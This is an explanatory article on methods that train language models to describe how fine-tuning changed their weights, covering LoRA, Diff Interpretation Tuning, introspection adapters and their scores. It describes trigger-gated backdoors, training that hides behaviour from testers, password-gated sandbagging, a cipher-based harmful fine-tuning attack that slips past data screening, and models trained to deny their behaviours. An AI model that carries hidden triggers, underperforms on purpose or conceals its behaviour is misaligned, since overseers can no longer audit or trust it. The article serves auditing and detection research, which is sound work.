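# Training language models to describe their own weight changes

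## What is a weight difference, and what would it mean to describe one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into a prediction. To adapt a model to a new purpose, developers usually fine-tune it, which means they take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical dialogues or a company's past replies to customers. This produces a second model with the same architecture and somewhat different weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, number by number, gives the weight difference, also called the "weight diff" or "weight update" in some papers.

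The base model and the weight difference together fully determine how the fine-tuned model behaves, but a person looking at the weight difference learns almost nothing. It consists of a few billion small decimals, and a person can't see from them that, for example, the model now gives riskier financial advice. Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned thousands of models in ways they chose, so that they know what changed in each, and used those models as examples to train an add-on or a second network to describe a weight difference in words. If this worked well, anyone with a fine-tuned model of unknown origin could ask what the fine-tuning did and get a plain answer.

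### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a desired response. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Any weight may change, so the weight difference has as many entries as the model has weights. For GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, that is 175 billion.

Much of the work on describing weight differences relies on a cheaper technique. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. For an input x the layer now computes

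h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. The shared inner dimension r is the rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. The pairs of thin matrices from all the adapted layers make up the LoRA adapter, and in each layer the scaled product BA is the weight difference.

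A small case shows what rank 1 means. B is then a single column and A a single row (α is 1 here):

```
  B            A                    BA

[ 1 ]                        [ 0.5   0   -1 ]
[ 0 ]  ×  [ 0.5  0  -1 ]  =  [ 0     0    0 ]
[ 2 ]                        [ 1     0   -2 ]

      W                BA                W + BA

[ 1  0  2 ]     [ 0.5   0   -1 ]     [ 1.5   0    1 ]
[ 0  3  1 ]  +  [ 0     0    0 ]  =  [ 0     3    1 ]
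[ 4  1  0 ]     [ 1     0   -2 ]     [ 5     1   -2 ]
```

Every row of BA is a multiple of A, so the six numbers in B and A determine all nine of its entries. For the input (2, 1, 0), multiplying by A gives 0.5·2 + 0·1 − 1·0 = 1, and the output shifts by one copy of B, from (2, 3, 9) to (3, 3, 11). For the input (2, 1, 1), multiplying by A gives 0 and the output stays at (4, 4, 9), so even in this toy example some inputs do not reveal the change. A determines which inputs trigger the change, and B determines what it adds to the output. A real model stacks many adapted layers with nonlinear steps between them, so nobody can read its behavior off the matrices this way.

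The reduction grows with the size of the matrix. At 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of attention matrix. They also found that a rank of one or two can be enough. Without adapters this small, a university group probably could not make several thousand fine-tuned models for a single experiment.

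### The task of answering questions about a difference

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) formalized the problem as WeightDiffQA in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The input is a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′, and a natural-language question q about the differences between them, and the output is a natural-language answer to q. Under this definition, understanding a weight difference means answering such questions accurately, and understanding it comprehensively means being able to answer any of them.

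Suppose fine-tuning has taught M′ to bring basketball into its answers. If q is "What topic were you trained on?", a correct answer is "the NBA". But q could also be "Do you treat some users differently from others?" or "Which of your new habits would your developers like least?" A method that handles only one fixed question covers a small part of the task. The experiments of Goel and colleagues are limited to this part, using one fixed question for each kind of model.

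The definition doesn't specify how a method should produce its answer. Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), a method from the researchers who proposed the definition, trains one LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change, whereas *LoRAcles*, a 2026 conference paper, presents separate language models that take the LoRA weights as input. The definition also doesn't limit the size of the difference. If M were an untrained network with random weights, the difference would contain everything M′ had learned, and WeightDiffQA would amount to answering arbitrary questions about a whole model. DIT's test cases involve much smaller changes that one short answer can cover.

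### Why the training data and ordinary tests may not reveal a change

Reading the fine-tuning data instead is not always practical. Goel and colleagues point out that developers often do not disclose the data, and that some datasets are too large to go through. The data can also look harmless. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a known attack recipe to build nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The first stage taught each model its cipher on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. The second used 317 harmful requests and answers, all encrypted. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service and screens customers' uploads would find innocent text followed by gibberish, and the finished model behaves normally on plain English requests.

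Even when people can read the training data, they may not be able to tell what a model learned from it. Shenoy and colleagues list several unwelcome effects of fine-tuning, including emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves much more broadly.

The other alternative is behavioral probing, which means sending prompts to the fine-tuned model and studying its replies. This works if the behavior appears on prompts that the tester thinks to try. It can fail when the behavior depends on a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches it on. In one of DIT's test models, the trigger is the opening "Your SEP code is 432", followed by three more digits. When a user starts with that opening and asks whether language models are smart, the model compares them to star players on an NBA team. If the code begins with 123 instead, or there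 is no code, the model answers like an ordinary assistant.

Goel and colleagues trained for this concealment directly. The training rewarded the basketball answers on prompts with the right code and penalized any departure from the base model's probabilities on prompts with a wrong code or none. Prompts without a code counted five times as much as the others. Fine-tuning like this removes the evidence a tester would look for. A tester who knew the format could try all one thousand three-digit prefixes, but someone who had never heard of SEP codes would have no reason to try them.

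### Implanted behaviors and the known answer

Explanations of what happens inside a neural network are often hard to check because nobody knows the true explanation. To get around this, researchers choose a behavior first and then train it into a model. They can then compare a method's explanation with this implanted behavior.

A weight difference with a known topic is easy to build. For the hidden topics, Goel's group picked a topic, told GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) to answer 270 questions as a big fan of it, and fine-tuned a rank-1 adapter on the results, using the trigger arrangement above. They did this for 4,760 topics. No step requires insight into the weights, since ordinary training finds suitable numbers. No comparable recipe exists for getting from the numbers back to the topic. Goel and colleagues describe WeightDiffQA as the inverse of the much simpler problem of constructing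 such pairs of models. This asymmetry is useful because every model built this way is a labeled example, which researchers can use to train a describer or hold back to test one.

However, the label describes the model imperfectly. It records what the researchers tried to implant, and the training sometimes fails. Shenoy and colleagues found that some models meant to show an odd habit only occasionally never showed it in testing. They kept these models in the training set because leaving them out made no significant difference. The hidden-topic models also sometimes fail to mention their topic when the trigger is present. In addition, the label covers only the intended change. If fine-tuning on basketball answers also happened to shorten the replies, a description that mentioned only the length would be accurate but would be scored as an error. Finally, a model with one planted habit is much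 simpler than most fine-tuned models in actual use, which may differ from their base models in many ways.

### What models can report without extra training

Fine-tuned models can, to some extent, state what they have learned. If they could do so fully, none of this machinery would be necessary. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, without training them to describe the behavior, and then asked them about it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had learned to make risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in deciding between two lotteries.

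Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of Betley's settings on openly available models. For the first, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, on choices such as a 50% chance of a large reward against a smaller certain one. In one question they told the model it had been fine-tuned on lottery choices and asked for the direction in one word; in another they asked it to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. They classified all of the answers as self-aware. A second model, trained to write insecure code, gave self-aware answers 82% of the time. A third, trained to get the other player in a word game to say a secret word, reached 72% for one word and 68% for another. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer did nearly as well (100%, 85%, 66% and 56%), though these figures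 are for the best layer in each setting.

These rates are high, but the questions make the right answer much easier to give. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has two possible answers, and one of the word-game questions lists ten words, including the secret one. Bozoukov's group also give no score for the models before fine-tuning, so the base model may have given some unknown share of these answers anyway. One of their side experiments suggests that this share is not large. They pushed a model's internal activations in a direction taken from the wrong setting (risk instead of code, or the reverse), and only 10% to 22% of the answers then counted as self-aware.

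Models do much worse on open questions. When Goel and colleagues asked their hidden-topic versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, what topic they had been trained on, the answers averaged 1.21 on a scale whose lowest grade is 1. Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen3 models without a trained adapter correctly described their implanted behavior less than 10% of the time, with no improvement between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. These results are not directly comparable with Betley's, since the models differ and Goel's topics appear only when a trigger is present. Still, untrained self-report seems to work best when the question already names what changed, and a person examining an unknown model cannot ask that question because they don't know what changed.

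Some evidence suggests that training could help. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also cites work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weightings of different attributes. The model could report these weightings fairly accurately, and training on self-report made its reports more accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that deployed models describe themselves in generic terms because ordinary training does not select for accurate self-description, not because they are incapable of it.

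### How researchers score a description

Descriptions are free text, so in all of this work another language model compares each one with the label. Researchers use three measures, which are not interchangeable.

For hidden topics, Goel and colleagues have a judge model grade how similar the guess is to the true topic, from 1 to 5, and tell it to choose the lower grade when in doubt. In their paper's examples, an exact match on the Harlem Renaissance got a 5. "Artistic Expression" got a 4 when the true topic was art exhibitions, and "Jazz Education" got a 3 when it was jazz documentaries. "Looping" got a 2 when the topic was the Möbius strip, and a guess of the Great Wall of China got a 1 when it was the Vietnam War.

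A worthless guess scores 1, not 0. An average of 3 could come from guesses that are all mediocre or from a mix of perfect and worthless ones.

The verbalization rate is the share of a model's answers that the judge marks, yes or no, as correctly stating the implanted behavior. Shenoy and colleagues instruct the judge to accept a description in the right category even if its details are inaccurate. For a model that deliberately underperforms on number theory, "math problems" passes. For a model whose replies run too long, "I have issues with response length" passes, although it does not specify whether the replies are too long or too short. "I sometimes communicate poorly" fails because it is too generic.

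The most lenient measure counts a success if at least one of k attempts is right, with no penalty for wrong attempts. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, an investigating agent submits ten predictions per model and succeeds if at least one is correct. For the cipher models, the number of predictions was five. If each attempt had an independent chance p of being right, the chance of success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a method that is right one time in ten would succeed 65% of the time with ten attempts.

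Real attempts on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The model card for *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, one of the weight-reading models, reports that the same answers on 20 held-out models score 45% if any attempt may count and 19.2% when averaged over attempts. Replacing the standard descriptions used as labels with loose paraphrases also inflates scores, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.5 according to the card for a sister model, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, which is scored on the best of six answers.

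## How is a model trained to describe its own weight difference?

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) trains a small LoRA adapter to make fine-tuned models describe their own weight differences. Goel and colleagues make several thousand fine-tuned models with known labels and attach the same adapter to each in turn. They train only the adapter, until the models answer a question about their own training with the right label. They then test the adapter on fine-tuned models that were not used to train it.

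The method and its adapter have had several names. Goel (2025) called the method "diff interpretation training" in *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*, an MIT thesis published shortly before the paper. Goel and colleagues call the adapter an "introspection adapter" in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2026. Shenoy and colleagues use the same name for their own, more broadly trained adapter. The final paper uses "DIT-adapter" instead, which avoids confusion between the two.

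### From a label to a trained adapter

To create a model with a hidden topic, the researchers first choose a question, "What topic have you been trained on?", and its answer, the label, such as "Harry Potter". They then fine-tune a copy of the base model on replies that another language model wrote in the role of a Harry Potter fan, and freeze the copy's weights. They repeat this several thousand times, each time with a new label and a fresh copy of the base model.

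Only then does the DIT adapter come in. It is an ordinary LoRA adapter, of rank 16 in the main experiments, and it modifies every linear layer of the network except the embedding layers. If δᵢ is the weight difference of fine-tuned model number i in one layer, and B and A are the adapter's thin matrices, the layer computes (leaving out the scaling constant)

h = Wx + δᵢx + BAx

Training adjusts only B and A, which all the fine-tuned models share. The base weights W and the weight differences δᵢ stay fixed, but the researchers swap in a different δᵢ for each training example.

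To write down the loss, let M be the base model, Mᵢ the i-th fine-tuned model, D the DIT adapter, and ⊕ the operation of applying an adapter or weight difference to a model. Each training example consists of a model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. The adapter should minimize

L(D) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(Mᵢ ⊕ D, qᵢ, yᵢ)

where

ℓ(model, q, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The second line is the usual fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the tokens of the correct answer. DIT averages this loss over many models, whereas ordinary fine-tuning averages it over many texts for a single model.

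### One training step

Goel and colleagues illustrate the method with the Harry Potter model. Suppose its secret code begins with 518. The numbers below are invented.

The training program loads this model's weight difference, adds the DIT adapter, and feeds in the question about the topic, without the code. Early in training the adapter has almost no effect, so the model tends to answer as an ordinary assistant would, perhaps saying that it learned from a wide range of text. Suppose the label consists of two tokens, "Harry" and "Potter", and the model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.0001 and "Potter", given "Harry", a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.0001 − ln 0.9, or about 9.3. The program works out how a small change to each number in B and A would affect this loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. If the two probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.5.

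The next example might be a model whose topic is beekeeping. The question is the same but the label is different, so an adapter that had only learned to produce "Harry Potter" would incur a large loss. The weight difference is the only input that differs between examples. An adapter that ignored it could at best learn the list of training topics and spread its probability evenly over them. With 4,660 different topics, its average loss would be ln 4,660, about 8.4, so the adapter has to use the weight differences to achieve a lower loss.

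The adapter might achieve a low training loss by memorizing each of the 4,660 weight changes, which would not help it describe a new one. Testing it on held-out models checks for this.

It is less clear how the adapter gets the topic out of the model. Fine-tuning penalized the model for departing from the base model whenever the code was missing, and the DIT question does not contain the code. In the discussion under Goel and colleagues' post presenting the method, one of them guessed that the adapter elicits the concept and then puts it into the right format. Their experiments do not establish this.

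### Why the adapter is also an interpreter

The adapter is added to a fine-tuned model so that the model can describe itself. Goel and colleagues also give a second account of the adapter, which explains why they chose this design.

A plain machine learning approach to WeightDiffQA would train an interpreter, a network that takes in a weight difference δ and a question q and outputs an answer. This requires choosing the kind of network and finding a way to feed it δ, which is unwieldy. Goel and colleagues fine-tune the base model itself to be the interpreter. They reason that it already "understands" a weight difference to some extent, because applying the difference changes how it behaves. They can then input δ by adding it to the interpreter's weights, so they don't need a separate encoder.

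If the interpreter is the base model plus an adapter D, then giving it δ produces (M ⊕ D) ⊕ δ. In the first account, the result is (M ⊕ δ) ⊕ D. These are the same network because weight changes add. If an entry in W is 1, the fine-tuning adds 0.5, and the adapter adds 0.2, the result is 1.7 in either order.

The weights simply add, but the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model runs, go through nonlinear steps, so the adapter's effect in a late layer depends on what the fine-tuning did in earlier ones. This is presumably why one fixed adapter can produce thousands of different answers. But Goel and colleagues point out that the adapter could also interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. The combined network also has no access to the original model, so it cannot run M on a prompt and compare. They suggest that a better architecture would give the interpreter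 access to the model's internals both with and without the change.

The group had earlier tried to make a weight difference readable by using a soft prompt, a sequence of artificial input vectors. According to the same discussion under their post, they trained the soft prompt to make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. The two models did behave very similarly, but when the group tried to interpret the soft prompts, the prompts resembled neither the true difference nor the trigger. Compressing a change into a smaller object apparently doesn't make it readable, whereas DIT trains directly for a readable answer.

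### The hidden-topic models

To get a wide range of topics, Goel and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 100 categories and GPT-4o-mini for 100 topics in each. They removed duplicates, which left 7,930 topics, and randomly chose 4,760 of them. They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of the resulting models and held out 100, whose topics included the Roman Senate, predicate logic, Pac-Man and Lady Gaga.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 450 open-ended questions across 45 subject areas and ten styles, including corporate, poetic and typo-filled. The researchers picked six of the styles at random and used the 270 questions in those styles for fine-tuning.

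The training that hides a topic behind its code minimizes, at each step,

L = (1/7) · (ℓ_correct + KL_wrong + 5 · KL_none)

Here ℓ_correct is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the fan's reply to a prompt with the right code. The two KL terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for a prompt with a wrong code and one for a prompt with no code. They measure how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities are from the base model's, and are zero when the two match exactly.

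Training a hidden-topic change for Qwen3-4B took 29.1 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, which costs about 1.6 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour, so all 4,760 cost about $77. The researchers saved time by training several changes at once. The inputs in a batch share the base model's weights, but each passes through its own pair of thin matrices.

An adapter trained for Qwen3-4B only fits models derived from Qwen3-4B, so each base model needs its own collection of weight differences. Five base models with 4,760 topics each and two with 8,860 news headlines each give 41,520 weight differences, consistent with the group's figure of more than 40,000.

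### The news models

The second dataset tests whether an adapter can produce a whole sentence about what a model has learned, not just a hidden topic of a word or short phrase. GPT-4o-mini wrote 8,860 headlines in 100 news categories, then 100 short stories for each headline. One headline is "A championship dragon boat race thrilled crowds during Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration."

The stories never state the headline. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to cover only a couple of the headline's words in any one sentence, put filler in between, and write in a given role, such as a skeptical thinker. In one of the Vancouver stories, an early paragraph mentions crowds in the city, the next describes the dragon boats and their paddlers, and a third mentions the summer celebration, with remarks in between about training and the environmental impact of large events. A model fine-tuned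 on 100 such stories learns about the event without being given a summary of it.

Goel and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on each set of stories, always with the same prompt, "Please generate a short news story." They kept 100 of these models for testing and used 8,760 to train a second DIT adapter, which answers the question "What news headline have you been trained on?" Unlike the hidden topics, the event has no secret trigger, so anyone who enters the training prompt will probably get a story about it.

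These changes were even quicker to make, taking 3.7 seconds each on Qwen3-4B and costing about $19 for the whole set. Generating the stories, roughly 200 million tokens, cost about $120, but the same stories can be reused for every base model.

### Scores on held-out models

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, graded each answer from 1 to 5. Each row below covers 100 held-out models, so the numbers in the last three columns can be read as counts or percentages.

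| Task | Base model | Average | Graded 5 | Graded 4 | Graded 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.29 | 68 | 14 | 18 |
| Hidden topic | Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| Hidden topic | Qwen3-8B | 4.71 | 84 | 11 | 5 |
| Hidden topic | Gemma3-1B | 4.14 | 72 | 7 | 21 |
| Hidden topic | Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 86 | 11 | 3 |
| Headline | Qwen3-4B | 4.22 | 46 | 39 | 15 |
| Headline | Gemma3-4B | 4.56 | 66 | 25 | 9 |

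The two 4-billion-parameter models have the same scores in the preprint by Goel and colleagues as in the conference version. The scores are high because most answers are essentially right rather than roughly right. Without the adapter, these models' answers to the same question average barely above the minimum score of 1 for hidden topics and exactly 1.00 for headlines.

The smallest models do worse. On Gemma3-1B, 16 of the 100 answers got the lowest grade. The Qwen3 models didn't improve from 4 to 8 billion parameters, but their scores were already close to the maximum.

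The headline scores need more caution because a generated headline can have the right subject but the wrong facts. One original headline reported that officials had diverted library renovation money to road repairs. In the adapter's version, which received a 3, officials delayed road repairs after the funds were redirected, which reverses the effect on the roads. For a headline about a campaign to remove armed officers from schools, the adapter produced one about a campaign to remove school uniforms, which received a 2. Even a 5 doesn't guarantee that every detail matches. The adapter's dragon boat headline mentioned more than 10,000 spectators, a figure absent from the original.

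The judge can also be generous with topics. It gave a 4 to "science" when the topic was the unfalsifiable claim, and to "statistics" when it was the confusion of correlation and causation. Most hidden-topic answers received a 5, however, so leniency about 4s has little effect on the results. Goel and colleagues also rescored the answers by embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two phrases, and DIT again scored higher than the simpler methods. That measure is imperfect too. It gave a fairly high score to "Halo" for the halo effect in marketing, and a low one to "Pythia" for the Oracle of Delphi, although Pythia was the oracle's priestess.

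A bigger limitation is that the held-out topics, though new to the adapter, come from the same generator and the same 100 categories as the training topics. Four of them begin with "Quantum", and since the split was random, the training set probably contains many more like them. The question, the fine-tuning recipe and the form of the trigger are also the same as in training. The results therefore show that the adapter can identify a new topic when the weight change is of a kind it was trained on. When Goel and colleagues tested each adapter on the other dataset's models, it did hardly better than no adapter.

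### How many labeled models the adapter needs

Goel and colleagues trained further adapters for Qwen3-4B on smaller numbers of hidden-topic models and tested all of them on 100 held-out models.

| Training models | Average score | Graded 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1% |
| 9 | 1.16 | 2% |
| 18 | 1.60 | 7% |
| 36 | 2.32 | 22% |
| 72 | 3.24 | 44% |
| 145 | 3.78 | 58% |
| 291 | 4.17 | 69% |
| 582 | 4.49 | 78% |
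| 1,165 | 4.73 | 89% |
| 2,330 | 4.55 | 80% |
| 4,660 | 4.78 | 88% |

An adapter trained on four or nine models is useless on new ones, presumably because it has learned just those few labels. Trained on 72, it already names 44% of the held-out topics almost exactly, even though none of them was among its training labels. This is fairly strong evidence that memorization isn't the whole explanation. The topic has to come from the fine-tuned model, and the adapter learns some general way to extract it.

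The score falls between 1,165 and 2,330 models, although Goel and colleagues describe the improvement as steady. With 100 test models, the standard error of an average in this range is about 0.1, so the drop could be due to chance. Either way, the first 1,200 or so models, which cost roughly $19 to fine-tune, give most of the benefit on this test, and more models of the same kind add little.

The value in the last row is 4.78, while the main result for the same number of training models is 4.76. The project's public weights collection, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, has separate files for the two adapters, which suggests that they come from separate training runs and that the difference is ordinary variation.

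Goel and colleagues varied the adapter's rank from 1 to 128 and found no significant effect on the standard hidden-topic test. A rank-1 adapter has a sixteenth as many trainable parameters as the one in the main experiments, so what it learns must be quite compact. This fits the guess that the adapter mostly brings out and formats something the fine-tuned model can already produce.

### What a single fixed question leaves untested

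The loss allows a different question for every example, but these experiments train each adapter on only one. So the adapter doesn't need to use the question's meaning. It learns to turn a weight difference into a particular type of label, much as an image captioner turns a picture into a caption.

The hidden-topic models could be asked other questions with known answers. For example, the answer to "Do you treat some users differently from others?" should be yes for every model, because users who enter the right code get different replies. But the adapter was trained only to answer with a topic, so it might well respond to this question with "Harry Potter" too. The scores don't even cover rewordings of the original question.

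The fixed question also requires the person asking to know what kind of change to look for. Asking about a topic presupposes that there is one. Every model used in training did have one, so the adapter was never trained to answer that nothing had changed. If a model had changed in several ways at once, a single label would also leave out most of the change.

The training target also starts with the first token of the label, so the model has to arrive at its answer in a single pass through its layers, without reasoning first. That may be enough to name a topic that the fine-tuning made prominent. To say which of several new habits is the most worrying, the model would have to identify the habits and then compare them. Goel and colleagues expect that harder questions like this would need extended reasoning before the answer, and that teaching the model to reason this way would probably take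 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers instead of showing it the exact words to produce.

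## What does training on many kinds of behavior add?

A DIT adapter works only on models of the kind used to train it. Goel and colleagues attribute this to their small, narrow training data, and suggest that more varied weight differences and questions might help. Shenoy and colleagues tried this in April 2026. They kept DIT's basic method but used eight categories of behavior, asked many different questions and added a second training stage. Their main base model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model nearly nine times the size of the largest model in the DIT experiments.

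Model size and the variety of training behaviors both helped a great deal on new models from the categories used in training. Variety helped much less on unfamiliar kinds of behavior, at least for the 14-billion-parameter model the researchers used to measure its effect.

### The eight categories

The training set consists of 682 fine-tuned models, each with one labeled behavior.

| Category | Models | Example |
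|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence in users, alongside unrelated quirks |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only if given a password |
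| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |

The quirks resemble DIT's hidden topics without the secret code, while other categories add difficulties that DIT's models lacked. A rare quirk appears in only 6% to 15% of a model's 10,000 training examples. If the finished model shows it 6% of the time, a tester who sends ten prompts will see nothing unusual more often than not. The heuristic models follow a crude rule when making a choice, such as picking whichever database covers the most years. Their behavior shows in their decisions, and they need not bring up any particular subject.

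Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. To build these models, Shenoy and colleagues sorted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, by type of task. They took wrong answers from the real mistakes of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and right answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model.

The obscured malign models have often changed in several ways at once. In the hardest of four groups, a quarter of the training examples show the harmful behavior, half show two unrelated quirks, and the rest are ordinary replies. Each model has only one label, so the adapter has to learn to report the harmful behavior even though the quirks appear in twice as many examples.

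The labels are first-person statements. For the roleplay models, the researchers had a language model condense each persona's description into a sentence such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm." This label includes a motive, which may not be evident from a reply that plays down a risk.

### Keeping the adapter from using incidental cues

If every example in a model's fine-tuning data mentioned tidal pools, the training might push the model toward tidal pools on every prompt, including questions about its own behavior. An adapter could then do well by naming whatever subject was unusually active. It would have learned to spot a side effect of narrow training that might be absent from models with more ordinary training. Julian Minder and colleagues had already found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations.

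Shenoy and colleagues used different controls for different categories. To make the heuristic data, they gave GPT-4o-mini a rule and had it solve problems using that rule. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove any mention of the rule from the solutions while keeping the reasoning and the final choice. The resulting fine-tuning data contains many decisions that fit the rule, with varying numbers and wordings, but not the rule itself.

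The researchers trained each backdoored model on 1,500 to 2,000 examples with the behavior and 1,000 without it. Half of those 1,000 contain a trigger that no model uses, and the other half contain triggers from ten other backdoored models. The reply is ordinary in both cases, so the model has to learn its own trigger instead of reacting to anything odd in the prompt. The sandbagging data includes fake passwords for the same reason, and three quarters of the answers in that data are correct.

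The researchers also mixed ordinary chat into several categories. Ordinary replies make up most of the rare-quirk data but at most a quarter of the regular quirk data, which contain only 500 of them. The heuristic data contain none. These controls probably weaken the incidental cues without removing them.

### More varied questions

The introspection adapter trains on about 100 question-and-answer examples per model. The questions include "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" and "Which potentially harmful tendency is most characteristic of how you operate?" The second could help with the obscured malign models, since the adapter has to ignore harmless quirks to answer it.

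This variety makes the adapter easier to use than DIT's, because the person asking no longer has to know that the change involves, say, a topic. It also creates a shortcut, because the wording depends on the category and the adapter can learn what kind of answer each question calls for. The question for heuristic models also describes the task. If the task is choosing a home, only a few rules are plausible, such as picking the cheapest or the largest. If the held-out models received the same kinds of questions, as seems likely, some of the adapter's success on familiar categories comes from the question rather than the weight difference.

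The number of training examples per model seems to matter little. When Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B with 12 examples per model instead of 100, its verbalization rate fell by only 6%.

For a Llama adapter with six categories, they also added three types of training question that don't ask for an open description: general yes-or-no questions such as "Do you frequently make non-sequiturs?", questions about whether the model had a particular behavior, and requests to describe how it would behave on a given prompt. The adapter then judged correctly more than 90% of the time whether a proposed behavior was the model's own. This result is good but less striking than 90% on open questions would be, because guessing would get half of these right if "yes" and "no" were equally common. It shows that one adapter can handle several forms of question, although it was trained on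 all of them.

### The second training stage

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same kind of loss as DIT. This training raises the probability of the correct description but includes no wrong descriptions for the adapter to avoid. A fluent, specific and false description can therefore remain likely, especially for a model the adapter hasn't seen.

To correct this, Shenoy and colleagues added direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Most of the answers in these pairs came from the adapter itself. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviors before the first stage and trained the adapter on the other 90%. They then applied it to the models it had not seen, collected its reports, and had a judge model score each report from 1 to 10 against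 the label. They added the label with a score of 10 and several descriptions of unrelated behaviors with a score of 1.

Two reports form a valid pair for DPO if the better one scores at least 7 and beats the other by at least 2 points. In one example from the judge's instructions, the model withholds information when users might harm animals. The report "I will consistently reference animal welfare" gets a 9 because it identifies the central concern, while "I try to be helpful and accurate" gets a 3 because it could be true of any assistant. The researchers first took one pair from each available combination of scores, then filled the remaining places at random, so that the training includes both obvious and close comparisons.

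For a better report y⁺ and a worse report y⁻, the standard DPO loss is

ℓ = − ln σ( β · [ (ln P(y⁺) − ln P₀(y⁺)) − (ln P(y⁻) − ln P₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). P is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives a report with the adapter now in training, and P₀ is the probability it gave with the adapter as it stood after the first stage. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that starting point.

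The model that downplays fire risks can serve as an example, with invented numbers and β = 0.1. After the first stage, the correct report has a log-probability of −12, and a false report that the model discourages people from calling an ambulance has −8. The false report is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. At the start of DPO nothing has changed, so both differences in the formula are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training raises the correct report to −9 and lowers the false one to −13, the correct report becomes about 55 times as likely as the false one, and the loss falls to about 0.37.

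As the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in a pair grows, the loss flattens, so the pair changes the adapter less. The adapter also trains on its own typical errors, which the first stage never uses. But the researchers generated all the pairs before DPO began, so the training does not include any new errors that the adapter develops during DPO.

The judge gives a false report 1 or 2 points and a generic one 3 or 4, but the pairing rule requires the preferred report to score at least 7. DPO therefore never directly teaches the adapter to prefer a generic report to a false one. The 682 models also don't include one whose correct answer is that nothing changed.

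To measure the effect of the second stage, DPO, Shenoy and colleagues trained two adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on the same seven categories, leaving out benign roleplay. One adapter went through both stages, while the other had only supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the verbalization rate on held-out models from the training categories and on AuditBench, whose models have unfamiliar behaviors and were also trained to deny them. The gains were largest on AuditBench and the obscured malign models.

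The researchers hypothesize that DPO makes the adapter less likely to invent behaviors. This would explain the result, since an adapter that makes fewer false reports about a model with a known behavior has more chances to give the correct one. However, the verbalization rate measures only how often the adapter correctly describes a behavior the model has, so it can't show whether the adapter invents fewer behaviors for models that have none to describe.

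They also mention the possibility that much of the first stage is redundant, and that DPO helps partly by making better use of some of its training models. This is based on an experiment without DPO, in which they trained adapters for Llama on all eight categories and gradually reduced the number of behaviors in each, and so the number of training models. With 40% of the behaviors, the adapter kept most of its performance on the training categories and all of it on AuditBench.

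### Larger models

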